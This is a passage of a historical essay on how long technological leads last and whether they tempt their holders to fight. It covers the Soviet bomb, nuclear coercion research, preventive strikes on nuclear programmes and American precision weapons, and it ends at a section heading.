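But they had evidence of a much larger programme. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had begun making very pure calcium. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. Pure calcium can be used to extract uranium metal from its compounds, and nobody had another use for so much of it. In mid-1947 a source inside the works supplied shipping papers for three railway wagons of calcium bound for Riehl's uranium plant near Moscow.

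The analysts calculated that the calcium was enough for up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and in a June 1947 report they inferred that the Soviet Union was building two large plutonium reactors. In the same report, they concluded that such a project could not be real because Soviet ore reserves were too small to support it. They had trusted an estimate of the reserves, based on prewar surveys, over a factory's shipping records. Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist who worked on the problem, blamed hubris. Steury suggests that physicists and engineers were used to hard data and distrusted what informants told them.

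The American project was a nearly perfect timetable for the Soviet one, although Steury also blames the analysts for using it that way. The Americans had tested a bomb thirty-one months after starting their first reactor in December 1942. In their June 1947 report, the analysts assumed, as the worst case, that Soviet scientists had just reached the same stage, which made January 1950 the earliest possible date for a Soviet test. In fact Kurchatov's first reactor had been running since Christmas 1946. If the analysts had known that, the same calculation would have given early August 1949, three weeks before the actual test.

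American analysts were also watching the wrong kind of reactor. A reactor can slow its neutrons with graphite or with heavy water, a rare form of water that is expensive to produce. In July 1949 a State Department official passed on the latest estimate, noting "definite proof" of a large Soviet heavy-water programme and not even a rumour of suitable graphite. If the Soviet Union relied on heavy water alone, he wrote, it could not make enough plutonium before mid-1951. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, Kurchatov had chosen graphite in 1946 because it was quicker. The official mentioned what looked like a finished plutonium plant, which had in fact been producing plutonium since February, but he thought the Soviets might have built it before they had anything to process.

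The same estimate predicted that the mines then in use would yield a total of about 2,500 tons of uranium and be exhausted by 1957. By Shamberg's figures, the Soviet Union passed that total during 1950, and the East German mines operated until 1990.

Espionage does not fully explain the forecasters' error. If Soviet scientists working without spies would have needed until 1951 or 1952 to build a bomb, a forecast of mid-1953 was too late even without Fuchs's help. American analysts did not believe at the time that Soviet spies had learned anything useful from the Manhattan Project.

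### What the test set off

Stalin wanted to keep the test secret so as not to spur the Americans on, but he didn't know that they had a system for detecting nuclear tests. It had begun routine operation only that spring. Its first 111 alarms were set off by earthquakes and other natural events, and the 112th by the Soviet bomb. When Truman announced the test on 23 September, the Soviet government did not admit to it, and implied that it had had the bomb since 1947.

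The American reaction was as large as Stalin had feared. Edward Teller and other physicists wanted a crash programme for a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to fuse hydrogen and can be a thousand times as powerful. In October a panel of scientists under Oppenheimer advised against it. Truman reportedly asked his advisers only whether the Russians could build one, and when they said yes he decided he had no choice. He announced the decision on 31 January 1950. Soviet physicists were already working on a hydrogen bomb, and Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design it, later wrote that Stalin would have taken any American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

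The test also led to NSC 68, though Truman was slow to fund the rearmament it proposed until the Korean War began in June 1950. By 1953 defence spending had nearly quadrupled. The official count of American nuclear weapons rose from 170 in mid-1949 to about 18,600 in 1960 and peaked at 31,255 in 1967. Some of this growth would have happened without the test, as Truman had ordered a review of bomb production in July 1949, a month earlier. But Krepon points out that nobody had foreseen arsenals of that size when the competition began.

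The Americans were responding to an arsenal that the Soviet Union had not yet built. In October 1949 the US Air Force judged that Soviet bombers could already carry atomic bombs to the north-western United States and return. But according to Burr, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and began making them in quantity in 1953. Holloway found, in research summarised by Carnegie Quarterly, that Stalin did not think the test had made his country secure. Although he had broken the monopoly, his position was arguably worse for several years because he faced a much better armed United States.

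Whether the bomb encouraged Stalin to approve the invasion of South Korea is still disputed. Burr says it did, citing the Russian scholar Evgueni Bajanov, who wrote that Stalin was by then more confident of "the Communist bloc's strength". That phrase covers the communist victory in China as well as the bomb. Better evidence comes from a Soviet record of Stalin's talks with Kim Il Sung in April 1950, which the historian Kathryn Weathersby published in 2002. Stalin told Kim that the mood in the United States was against intervening, and that the Soviet bomb reinforced that mood.

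However, Holloway's argument from the tiny Soviet stockpile and Stalin's own behaviour both suggest that the bomb had a limited effect on his decision to back Kim's invasion. Stalin told Kim not to expect Soviet troops, and when the Americans did intervene, he hid the role of Soviet pilots. The bomb seems to have made him think an American response was less likely, but not to have made him willing to risk a war if he was wrong. The Communist victory in China and the withdrawal of American troops from South Korea in 1949 probably influenced him more.

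### How long later leads lasted

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared six technology races between the superpowers in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of advanced AI. He put the follower's lag at 49 months for the atomic bomb, 36 for the hydrogen bomb, four for satellites, one for human spaceflight, four for intercontinental missiles and 60 for missiles with several independently aimed warheads, known as MIRVs. He concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical.

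Bostrom's figures are sound, but two of them depend heavily on what counts as having the technology.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, first test | United States, 16 July 1945 | Soviet Union, 29 August 1949 | 49 |
| Hydrogen bomb, any large fusion yield | United States, 1 November 1952 | Soviet Union, 12 August 1953 | 9 |
| Hydrogen bomb, two-stage design | United States, 1 November 1952 | Soviet Union, 22 November 1955 | 37 |
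| Intercontinental missile, first full-range flight | Soviet Union, 21 August 1957 | United States, 28 November 1958 | 15 |
| Intercontinental missile, in service | United States, September 1959 | Soviet Union, January 1960 | 4 |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, 4 October 1957 | United States, 31 January 1958 | 4 |
| MIRV missile, in service | United States, June 1970 | Soviet Union, spring 1975 | about 58 |

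Bostrom's table dates the Soviet hydrogen bomb to 1953, but his 36-month gap between the American and Soviet bombs ends in 1955. The 1953 device got most of its energy from ordinary fission and was about a twenty-fifth as powerful as the American device of 1952. But the American device was the size of a small building, and no aircraft could carry it. The Soviet Union dropped a two-stage bomb from an aircraft in November 1955, six months before the United States first did so, in a test, although the United States had stocked such bombs since 1954.

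For missiles Bostrom counts deployed systems, which puts the United States first. By first full-range flight the Soviet Union was ahead by fifteen months.

The table also compares only two countries, both of which gave these weapons the highest priority. Bostrom's own list of dates shows that France needed fifteen years to match the American atomic bomb and China nineteen. A leader should expect a rival to catch up quickly if that rival is rich, frightened and willing to impose hardship on its people.

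### Which leads could be used

The American atomic lead was most useful from about 1951 to 1954, after the monopoly had ended, so the date of a first test is a poor guide to when a lead is useful. The hydrogen bomb prolonged the American advantage a little, but by then Soviet atomic bombs could reach western Europe.

The Soviet lead in missiles was the shortest technological lead that a government seriously tried to exploit. After *Sputnik*, the first satellite, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. On 27 November 1958, the day before the first full-range flight of an American missile, he gave the Western powers six months to leave Berlin. They stayed and made few concessions, and in 1961 he settled for a wall around the western half of the city. The Soviet Union still had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, because its first model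 was too cumbersome to deploy in numbers. American satellite photographs had revealed how few there were by that September. But Khrushchev's bluff had fed fear of a "missile gap", which helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency, and the United States went on to build a thousand Minuteman missiles, leaving the Soviet Union further behind.

MIRVs gave the United States its longest lead and the most time to use that lead in bargaining. A missile carrying three separately aimed warheads can attack three targets, so MIRVs let a country attack more targets without building more launchers. In their first agreement to limit strategic weapons, signed in 1972, the two governments froze the number of missile launchers but did not restrict MIRVs. The American armed forces did not want to give up their advantage and the Soviet Union did not want to remain permanently behind, so neither side pressed hard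 for a ban that the other could accept.

The Soviet Union caught up in 1975 with bigger missiles. Its largest could carry eight warheads and later ten, while a Minuteman carried three. By the late 1970s, American strategists warned that a Soviet first strike could destroy most of the Minuteman force in its silos. In December 1974, Henry Kissinger, who had led the American side of the negotiations, told reporters he wished he had thought through the implications of a world with MIRVs more carefully in 1969 and 1970.

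## Nuclear powers against states without the bomb, 1950 to 2026

The Soviet test of 1949 ended the American nuclear monopoly over the Soviet Union, but no third country yet had a bomb, and few have built one since. Nine of the 193 members of the United Nations have nuclear weapons, so there are about 1,650 pairs of countries in which only one side has them and nearly 17,000 in which neither does. Political scientists have compared these pairs to find out whether having the bomb makes a state fight more often or helps it get its way.

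### How often one-sided pairs fight

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) found that disputes and wars were more likely when only one of two states had nuclear weapons, and that war was far less likely when both did. Taken literally, the results implied that two nuclear states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation* (Bell and Miller 2013) repeated the analysis and traced that figure to a computational error.

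Regression works poorly when the event being studied never occurs in the data, and Rauchhaus's data contained no war between two nuclear states. The method estimates the number by which nuclear weapons multiply the odds of war. With no wars to count, each smaller multiplier fits slightly better than the last, so the computer stops at a tiny, meaningless number.

The absence of wars is also weaker evidence of the bomb's effect than it seems. Suppose that two states in a dispute have a 1 in 1,000 chance of going to war in any year, and that the nuclear states have together lived through 500 such years, counting each pair separately. Even if the bomb made no difference, the average number of wars would be only 0.5, and the chance of seeing none would be about 61 per cent.

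Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, used methods better suited to rare events and found that pairs of states that both had the bomb were not significantly less likely to fight wars. Pairs in which only one state had it were more prone to low-level conflict, but not to war. Bell and Miller think this happens because states take on wider interests once they have the bomb. They found less support for the idea that a nuclear state uses its weapons as a shield while it attacks neighbours that have stronger armies.

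Even the finding on low-level conflict may result from which pairs of states are compared. In *Tempting Fate* (2019), Paul Avey counts sixteen wars between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state from 1945 to 2010, and nineteen between two states without the bomb. Since pairs without the bomb are about ten times as common, pairs with one nuclear state appear to go to war eight or nine times as often. But most pairs without the bomb, such as Bolivia and Mongolia, have no common border and nothing to fight about. The nuclear states are mostly large powers with interests on several continents, and some often fought weaker countries long before 1945.

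*Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (Suh 2023) shows that Bell and Miller's result depends heavily on including every pair of states in the world and on pooling them, which means comparing the United States and Iran with Bolivia and Mongolia instead of with the United States and Iran at an earlier date. *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons* (Suh 2022), a summary of the work, reports that nuclear states were no more likely than others to start military disputes, and less likely to be involved in them. However, comparing a pair with its own past gives no information about pairs that never fought.

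Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that earlier studies produced mixed results because they left out indirect conflict, in which states fight through others. They find that nuclear-armed pairs engage in significantly more of it.

### How often nuclear threats succeed

In the "Standoffs" chapter of *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann tested compellence using 210 episodes from 1918 to 2001 in which a state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. The American ultimatum to Iraq over Kuwait in 1990 therefore counts as a failure, although the United States went on to win the war.

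The table gives their success rates. The adjusted rows allow for conventional strength, the stakes, past conflicts and displays of force. The last row comes from a separate set of 348 territorial disputes between 1919 and 1995. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* (Perkovich, 2017), a review of the book, summarises that set.

| Comparison | With the bomb | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| All threats | 20% | 32% |
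| Only the challenger has the bomb, against all other threats | 16% | 33% |
| All threats, adjusted | 29% | 41% |
| Threats against non-nuclear targets, adjusted | 24% | 40% |
| Territorial disputes that ended in concessions | 35% | 36% |

The gap between 29 and 41 per cent is small enough to be chance, so the bomb probably doesn't make threats less effective. It is safer to conclude that nuclear weapons gave no visible help. This held when Sechser and Fuhrmann counted partial compliance as success and allowed limited force with fewer than 100 deaths. Nuclear states also did not push much harder in crises. They staged military shows of force in 78 per cent of their crises, compared with 74 per cent for other states.

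The evidence on the nuclear side is thin. Nuclear states made only ten successful threats between 1945 and 2001, and Perkovich points out that three of the ten are the same event, the withdrawal of Serbian heavy guns from around Sarajevo, counted once each for the United States, Britain and France. The demand that Serbia stop its violence in Kosovo is likewise counted three times among the failures.

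Kroenig, who had found that the side with more warheads tends to win crises between nuclear states, replied on the blog Duck of Minerva to an earlier version of the study. He complained that conventional strength and the stakes also had no significant effect in the main results. This is a good objection, because a test that cannot detect the effect of a bigger army may also miss the effect of a bomb.

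In *Roundtable XI-15* (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, 2020), a symposium on the book, Kyle Beardsley made the related point that the usual statistical tools can reject the hypothesis of no effect but cannot confirm it.

### Why the studies disagree

Beardsley and Victor Asal had reached nearly the opposite result in 2009, finding that a state with the bomb was more likely to prevail over one without it. The results differ mostly because the researchers counted different things. Beardsley and Asal studied international crises, and Sechser and Fuhrmann say that about 85 per cent of the crises in their database contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The database records an American victory and a Soviet defeat, though neither government had demanded anything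 of the other.

Selection also hides some of the effect researchers are trying to measure. Alexander Downes and Charles Glaser explain one form of this in *Compelling with the Bomb?* (2024). A weak state that expects to lose a confrontation with a nuclear power can give way before any threat is made. The states still resisting when a threat arrives are the most determined ones, and they have already taken the bomb into account. Even if nuclear weapons frightened nine governments out of ten into giving way early, the data would mainly cover the tenth, and threats would appear to have no effect.

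Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, make an exception for threats the target did not foresee. They expect the nuclear balance to affect the outcome directly in these cases, because the target had not allowed for it when it chose to fight. Their example is Japan in 1945. In an earlier draft, they also distinguish the dozens of threats made by nuclear states from threats to use nuclear weapons to change a rival's behaviour. They find only ten of the second kind since 1945, with three plausible successes: Japan, the Cuban missile crisis, and a Soviet threat to China in 1969. Sechser and Fuhrmann had examined most of the same cases and considered none an unequivocal success. With only ten cases, changing the verdict on one moves the success rate by ten percentage points.

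Beardsley adds two more kinds of selection. First, the states that build the bomb may tend to be ambitious or to have stubborn enemies, in which case their threats will often fail for reasons unrelated to the weapon. Second, a state may demand more once it has the bomb. If it used to demand one province and succeed a third of the time, and now demands two and still succeeds a third of the time, the bomb has helped it greatly even though its success rate has not changed.

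Sechser and Fuhrmann partly answer this. Only 51 per cent of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or the removal of a leader, against 72 per cent for other states, so the nuclear states were not choosing harder disputes. Some of their small demands also failed. North Korea kept the crew of the American spy ship *Pueblo* for eleven months in 1968, and Iran held American diplomats from 1979 to 1981, though releasing them would have done little harm to either country. A statistical model that jointly estimates who makes threats and whose threats succeed gave much the same result, but such models depend on assumptions about why states make threats. The study is strong evidence against the claim that a nuclear state can expect other states to obey its demands, but weaker evidence about the concessions governments make before anyone demands them.

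### China, Egypt and Argentina

Avey argues that states without the bomb still take on nuclear powers because a nuclear strike could destroy the thing in dispute, kill friendly civilians, drive away allies and encourage other countries to build bombs. A government without nuclear weapons can therefore fight as long as it doesn't endanger its opponent so badly that the opponent would accept those consequences. A strong country has to be as careful as the Soviet Union was over Berlin, so Avey predicts that when only one side has the bomb, wars will mostly be between a nuclear state and a much weaker one.

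A rival explanation is that strong non-nuclear states get what they want without fighting, which would leave only the weak to go to war. Avey tests this in an appendix, *Counting Wars in Nuclear Monopoly*. About 90 per cent of the disputes ended in a draw. In disputes that stopped short of war, the nuclear state won 41 and its opponent 20. The non-nuclear states that won were if anything weaker than those that lost. The nuclear state spent eight times as much per soldier as the typical winner, and four times as much as the typical loser. Avey warns that the numbers are small and that victory in a dispute is hard to define.

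In October 1950 China sent its army into Korea against American troops, when the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs. The Chinese government called its soldiers volunteers, which spared both countries a declared war, and it did not attack American bases in Japan. On 30 November President Truman told reporters that use of the bomb was under active consideration. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington in alarm. The Chinese offensive continued and took Seoul in January 1951. China had limited the war so that it threatened American troops but not the United States itself, and Washington's allies helped restrain Truman.

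When Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, most governments believed that Israel had nuclear weapons, though it had never admitted having them. President Anwar Sadat's army crossed the Suez Canal and at first dug in a few miles beyond it, well short of Israel's pre-1967 border. Syria tried to retake the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured in 1967. According to later testimony, Israeli Defence Minister Moshe Dayan proposed preparing a nuclear demonstration on the second day, and Prime Minister Golda Meir refused. Israel recovered using conventional weapons. Egypt lost the later battles but regained all of Sinai through a peace treaty.

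Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in April 1982. Its military rulers did not expect Britain to fight for the islands, so they had little reason to consider British nuclear weapons. They refused Britain's demand to withdraw. Some ships in the British fleet carried nuclear depth charges for use against submarines, but a nuclear attack over islands with 1,800 inhabitants was never a believable threat, and Britain had to land troops to recover them. British nuclear weapons do not explain Argentina's behaviour, and the case fits Avey's theory only in that Argentina did not threaten Britain itself.

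Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, find similarly mixed results across all crises from 1945 to 2000. Opponents of nuclear states held back from serious violence, but the bomb had little effect on how often crises occurred.

### Attacking a programme before it succeeds

A state is most at risk of attack shortly before it gets the bomb. Sobek, Foster and Robison found that the risk rises as a nuclear programme advances, especially in territorial disputes. It drops sharply once the state has the weapon, though not below the risk for states that never tried to build one. The model of preventive war would predict this pattern. *Unfair Fights*, a statistical study of conflict over new nuclear programmes, adds that preventive attacks are more likely when the attacker starts out much stronger, and that rivals of nearly equal strength are less of a worry than scholars used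 to think.

In the early 1960s the United States was far stronger than China, and China was close to building a nuclear bomb. President Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be extremely dangerous. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate a nuclear test ban, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. American officials also looked at air strikes and at sabotage by agents from Taiwan.

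Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued in 1964 against attacking China's nuclear plants. He argued that an attack might miss some of them, that China could rebuild within a few years, and that American superiority would keep a Chinese government with a handful of bombs cautious. That September, President Johnson and his advisers agreed that they would rather let China test than attack without provocation. China tested its first bomb on 16 October. American analysts had been watching a plant at Baotou that they took for a plutonium reactor, but the bomb used enriched uranium from elsewhere, so an attack on Baotou would have missed its source. In 1972 President Nixon visited Beijing to seek China's help against the Soviet Union.

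By 1969 the Soviet Union was also considering an attack on China's nuclear installations. In March, Soviet and Chinese troops had fought over Zhenbao Island, in the river between the two countries. In August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official over lunch in Washington how the United States would react if Moscow destroyed the installations. China already had the bomb but could not be sure that its few weapons would survive a Soviet strike. It refused to give up the island but, after several anxious weeks, agreed to talks about the border. Sechser and Fuhrmann called this a "feeble" Soviet victory, according to Downes and Glaser, who count it as a success. The scare also hurt Moscow by helping to push China towards the United States.

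### Iraq, Syria and Iran

Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad on 7 June 1981. France had built the reactor and international inspectors were monitoring it, so it would have been hard for Iraq to produce plutonium there unnoticed. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Iraqi scientists and studied Iraqi documents, concluded that the programme had drifted until the raid gave it direction. Saddam Hussein ordered a secret effort to enrich uranium, with many more people and much more money. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had come far closer to a bomb than outsiders had suspected.

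Defenders of the raid reply that Saddam wanted a bomb anyway and still had none ten years later. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary in 1991, thanked the Israeli air force commander for making the war against Iraq easier. Both sides are partly right, because the raid closed a slow route to a bomb but sped Iraq along another that nobody was inspecting. Iraq failed to get a bomb by the second route only because it invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed.

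Syria supports the case for bombing much better. In 2007 Israel found that Syria had nearly finished building a reactor in the desert with North Korean help, and asked President George W. Bush to destroy it. Bush declined, because American intelligence agencies were sure that it was a reactor but not that Syria had a weapons programme. Israeli aircraft bombed it on 6 September. Israel said nothing publicly for more than ten years, which let President Bashar al-Assad deny that there had been a reactor and spared him the need to retaliate. There is no sign that Syria tried to rebuild. It had one plant, built with foreign help that it could not easily replace, and from 2011 it was in a civil war.

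Iran had many plants and could build its own centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In April 2021 an explosion that Iran blamed on Israel damaged its main enrichment plant at Natanz. Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, its highest level yet and much closer to the roughly 90 per cent that weapons designers want. The announcement was also a move in negotiations with the United States, so the sabotage may have been only the immediate trigger.

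On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed several of its leading scientists. On 22 June American bombers hit Natanz and the enrichment plant at Fordow, deep inside a mountain. President Trump said the sites had been obliterated. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, and the Pentagon later said up to two years. Before the attacks, inspectors had measured about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for around ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Afterwards Iran stopped cooperating with the inspectors, and they could no longer say where the uranium was.

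The United States and Israel struck Iran again in 2026. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, judges that they have so far failed to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities or make it negotiate away its programme. Iran has not tested a bomb, so the attacks may have delayed one. But the attacks have also left the United States and Israel knowing much less about the programme, and Iran's leaders have seen that stopping short of a weapon did not protect them.

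In these cases, bombing worked best where the target country depended on a single plant it could not replace. It worked least well against a country with its own engineers, because the attacker could destroy machines more easily than the knowledge of how to make them.

### Democracies and preventive strikes

The Soviet Union made informal inquiries but did not strike, while Israel and the United States carried out every preventive strike described here. This counts against Schweller's claim that only authoritarian great powers fight preventive wars.

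Its defenders can answer that the targets were never great powers, as they could over Iraq in 2003, and that a raid is not a war. Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor killed eleven people, and its attack on Syria's reactor led to no fighting. Israeli leaders also described their targets as mortal enemies and their raids as self-defence, though the United Nations Security Council, with American support, unanimously condemned the 1981 attack. The answer works less well for Iran, where the fighting in June 2025 lasted twelve days and killed about a thousand Iranians, and the attackers struck again the following year.

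Limiting the claim to great powers also makes it harder to tell whether democracy or prudence explains restraint. In 1964 American officials decided not to attack China, a rising power under a dictatorship, mainly because they doubted that an attack would achieve much. Soviet leaders also held back from attacking China in 1969, though they had no voters to restrain them.

Dictatorships have bombed reactors as well. Iranian aircraft slightly damaged Osirak in September 1980, nine months before the Israelis destroyed it, and Iraqi aircraft hit Iran's unfinished reactor at Bushehr several times between 1984 and 1988. Iran and Iraq were already at war, so the raids did not start a preventive war, but neither government showed reluctance to attack the other's nuclear plants.

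## American precision weapons, 1972 to 2026

In 1981, Israeli pilots destroyed Osirak with unguided bombs, relying on their aircraft's computers to time the release. By 2025, when American crews attacked Fordow, they used satellite-guided bombs. In the years between, the United States held a lead in precision-guided weapons that lasted several times as long as its monopoly on the atomic bomb. It used these weapons in one war after another, which makes them the best case for judging whether a lead tempts its holder to fight more often.

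### The Dragon's Jaw

The Thanh Hoa bridge, which the Vietnamese called the Dragon's Jaw, carried a road and a railway across a river about 70 miles south of Hanoi. Most supplies heading south from the capital crossed it. Between 1965 and 1968 the United States flew some 870 sorties (flights by a single aircraft) against the bridge and lost eleven aircraft without bringing down a span.

President Nixon resumed the bombing of North Vietnam in the spring of 1972. *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (Watts, 2007), a history by a former air force officer, describes two attacks on the bridge that spring. On 27 April, cloud prevented the crews from using laser-guided bombs, and five television-guided bombs closed the bridge but did not bring it down. On 13 May, fourteen aircraft dropped 24 laser-guided bombs and 48 ordinary ones, and knocked one end of the bridge off its support.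 No train crossed it for the rest of the year, but lorries were soon using it again and the Americans had to return and bomb it. The new bombs were also much heavier than those of 1965, so guidance alone does not explain the damage.

A laser-guided bomb needs somebody to keep a laser beam on the target, usually from an aircraft. A sensor in the bomb's nose picks up the reflected light. The sensor has four quarters, and if one receives more light than the others, the bomb is off course and moves its fins to correct. The method fails in cloud or smoke. In 1972 the air force had only six laser pods that allowed a crew to hold the beam steady while dodging heavy anti-aircraft fire. It planned its raids around these pods and lost two of the pods in July.

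Engineers measure accuracy by the circular error probable, or CEP, the radius of the circle around the target in which half the bombs land. If the misses follow a bell curve, a bomb's chance of landing within a distance R of the target is 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²). A 2,000-pound bomb destroys most targets if it lands within about 20 feet. The accuracy figures below are from Watts.

| Bombs | CEP | Chance that one lands within 20 feet | Bombs needed for a 90% chance of one such hit |
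|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided, 1965–1968 | 500 feet | 0.11% | about 2,080 |
| Laser-guided, 1972 | 15 feet | 71% | 2 |

The number of bombs needed rises with the square of the error, so making a bomb 33 times as accurate cuts the number by a factor of about 1,100.

Precision weapons have never produced so large a gain in war, because crews misidentify targets, equipment breaks and commanders attack the same place twice to be sure. The GAO, which investigates government programmes for the US Congress, found that in the 1991 Gulf War American and allied aircraft dropped an average of 11 tons of guided bombs and 44 tons of unguided ones for each target they successfully attacked. The Pentagon had reported that the F-117 stealth bomber hit its targets 80 per cent of the time. The GAO put the rate at 41 to 60 per cent, which it still considered highly effective.

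Satellite guidance removed the need for clear air. The American JDAM, first used in combat over Serbia in 1999, is a kit that fits on the tail of an ordinary bomb. The aircraft gives the bomb the target's coordinates before release. Gyroscopes and accelerometers then track the bomb's movement, and signals from the Global Positioning System (GPS) correct the errors that build up. A GPS receiver calculates its position from how long signals take to arrive from four satellites. In the 1999 campaign, half of the JDAMs that B-2 bombers dropped landed within about four metres of the aiming point. A complete bomb cost less than 33,000 dollars, while a Tomahawk cruise missile cost nearly two million.

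A satellite-guided bomb will accurately hit the wrong building if someone gives it the wrong coordinates. On 7 May 1999 a B-2 dropped five JDAMs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. American officials said the CIA had meant to target a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away.

### Finding the target

Guided weapons were not an American invention. In September 1943 German bombers sank the Italian battleship *Roma* with radio-controlled bombs as it sailed to surrender to the Allies. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-made missiles. In 1973 Soviet-made anti-aircraft missiles did so much damage to the Israeli air force that Israel sent troops across the Suez Canal, partly to break up the missile batteries on the far side.

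None of these successes produced a lasting lead. Allied ships soon carried transmitters that jammed the German bombs' radio link, and in June 1982 Israeli aircraft destroyed 19 Syrian anti-aircraft missile batteries in one afternoon without a loss.

Besides accurate bombs, the Americans eventually had radar aircraft, satellites and drones to find targets, and communications fast enough to get the information to a crew before the target moved. *The Evolution of Precision Strike* (Watts 2013) classifies a precision strike as short-range or long-range by whether it needs such a network, regardless of how far the weapon flies. The F-117 that bombed Baghdad's telephone exchange in 1991 did not need one, because intelligence officers had found the building beforehand, much as their predecessors had found German factories. A drone attack on a Taliban commander in Pakistan by operators in Nevada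 depends on one entirely.

By this standard the American lead was incomplete even in 1991. Allied aircraft had almost no success against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, even when crews had just seen one launch a missile. American special forces did not learn to find and strike moving targets within minutes until the long hunt for al-Qaeda and Taliban leaders after 2001.

### Assault Breaker and Marshal Ogarkov

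American planners had been thinking about such a network since the 1970s, because they doubted NATO could stop a Soviet invasion of western Europe without nuclear weapons. A 1975 Pentagon study argued that conventional weapons with a "near zero miss" could do many of the jobs planned for nuclear ones. In 1978 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called Assault Breaker. An aircraft's radar would spot tanks far behind the front, and a missile would fly to the area and release many small munitions, each of which would steer towards a vehicle.

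By the end of 1982, tests in New Mexico had shown that the idea could work. No army fielded the complete system, although DARPA's *Assault Breaker* traces a later radar aircraft and other weapons to it. The US Air Force remained sceptical of guided bombs. Its commander in Europe pointed out that the weather there was bad for most of the year, and its fighter pilots took pride in their skill at aiming ordinary bombs. Watts thinks this culture, more than the technology, explains why the air force took nearly twenty years to build its plans around a weapon that had worked in 1972.

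The Soviet General Staff took Assault Breaker more seriously than the American air force did. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff from 1977 to 1984, wrote in May 1984 that new non-nuclear weapons would increase the destructive potential of conventional forces at least tenfold and bring them closer to weapons of mass destruction. Soviet writers described a "reconnaissance-strike complex" that would join sensors, computers and missiles. They expected each shot to have a 60 to 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, moving or stationary. The American equipment they were describing did not yet exist, and their estimate looks too high after the failed hunt for Scuds in 1991.

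The prospect of American precision weapons did not make Moscow noticeably more cautious about nuclear war, because the size of both nuclear arsenals had already made it cautious. FitzGerald (1987), in *Marshal Ogarkov and the New Revolution in Soviet Military Affairs*, found that the Soviet leadership had concluded by 1977 that neither side could win a nuclear war. FitzGerald also dates the Soviet decision to prepare for a purely conventional war to 1977, before Assault Breaker began. In 1983 Ogarkov wrote that only suicides would gamble on a nuclear first strike.

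There is better evidence that American precision weapons alarmed Soviet generals. They had spent a decade building up tank armies and thought they had an advantage in central Europe, which they now expected American missiles to cancel. According to Watts, the General Staff ran exercises in which NATO had weapons like Assault Breaker. But there is no sign that anyone in Moscow proposed attacking before the Americans could deploy them. The worst fear of those years, in the autumn of 1983, had more to do with the nuclear missiles that the United States was about to station in West Germany than with precision weapons.

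Ogarkov wanted reform, or at least much more money for electronics. In 1992 the journalist Leslie Gelb recalled Ogarkov telling him in 1983 that the Soviet Union could not catch up in modern weapons without an economic revolution, and that he doubted this was possible without a political revolution. Gelb published this after the Soviet collapse, which made the remark look prophetic. The Politburo removed Ogarkov from his post in September 1984. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power the following March, when Soviet computers were as much as ten years behind American ones. Watts writes that Gorbachev backed out of the military competition to rebuild the economy. Gorbachev had many other reasons, including falling oil prices and the war in Afghanistan. Precision weapons probably made it harder for his generals to argue that more tanks were worth the cost.

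### From 8 per cent to 68

The Gulf War made the weapons famous, although most of the bombs dropped in it were unguided.

| American-led air campaign | Share of munitions that were guided |
|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | just under 8% |
| Kosovo, 1999 | 29% |
| Iraq, 2003 | 68% |

The 1991 figure is from Watts, the 1999 figure from the U.S. Air Force's short official history *1999*, and the 2003 figure from the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical report that its commanders published at the end of the invasion. Other counts for 1991 differ. Air Force Magazine (2000) gives 9 per cent, which is about what you get by adding the 3,000 or so helicopter-fired guided missiles that Watts leaves out. A Pentagon official said in 1996 that the figure was 2 per cent, perhaps because he counted fewer kinds of weapon. According to the magazine, laser-guided bombs made up 4.3 per cent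 of the munitions in 1991 and did 75 per cent of the damage.

The percentage of guided weapons rose between the 1991 and 2003 wars mostly because the Americans and their allies cut their use of unguided bombs from more than 210,000 to fewer than 10,000. They used nearly the same number of guided weapons in both wars. NDIA, the American defence industry's association, has published a count of 17,162 for 1991, and the air force counted 19,948 in 2003.

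### Did precision make war easier to start?

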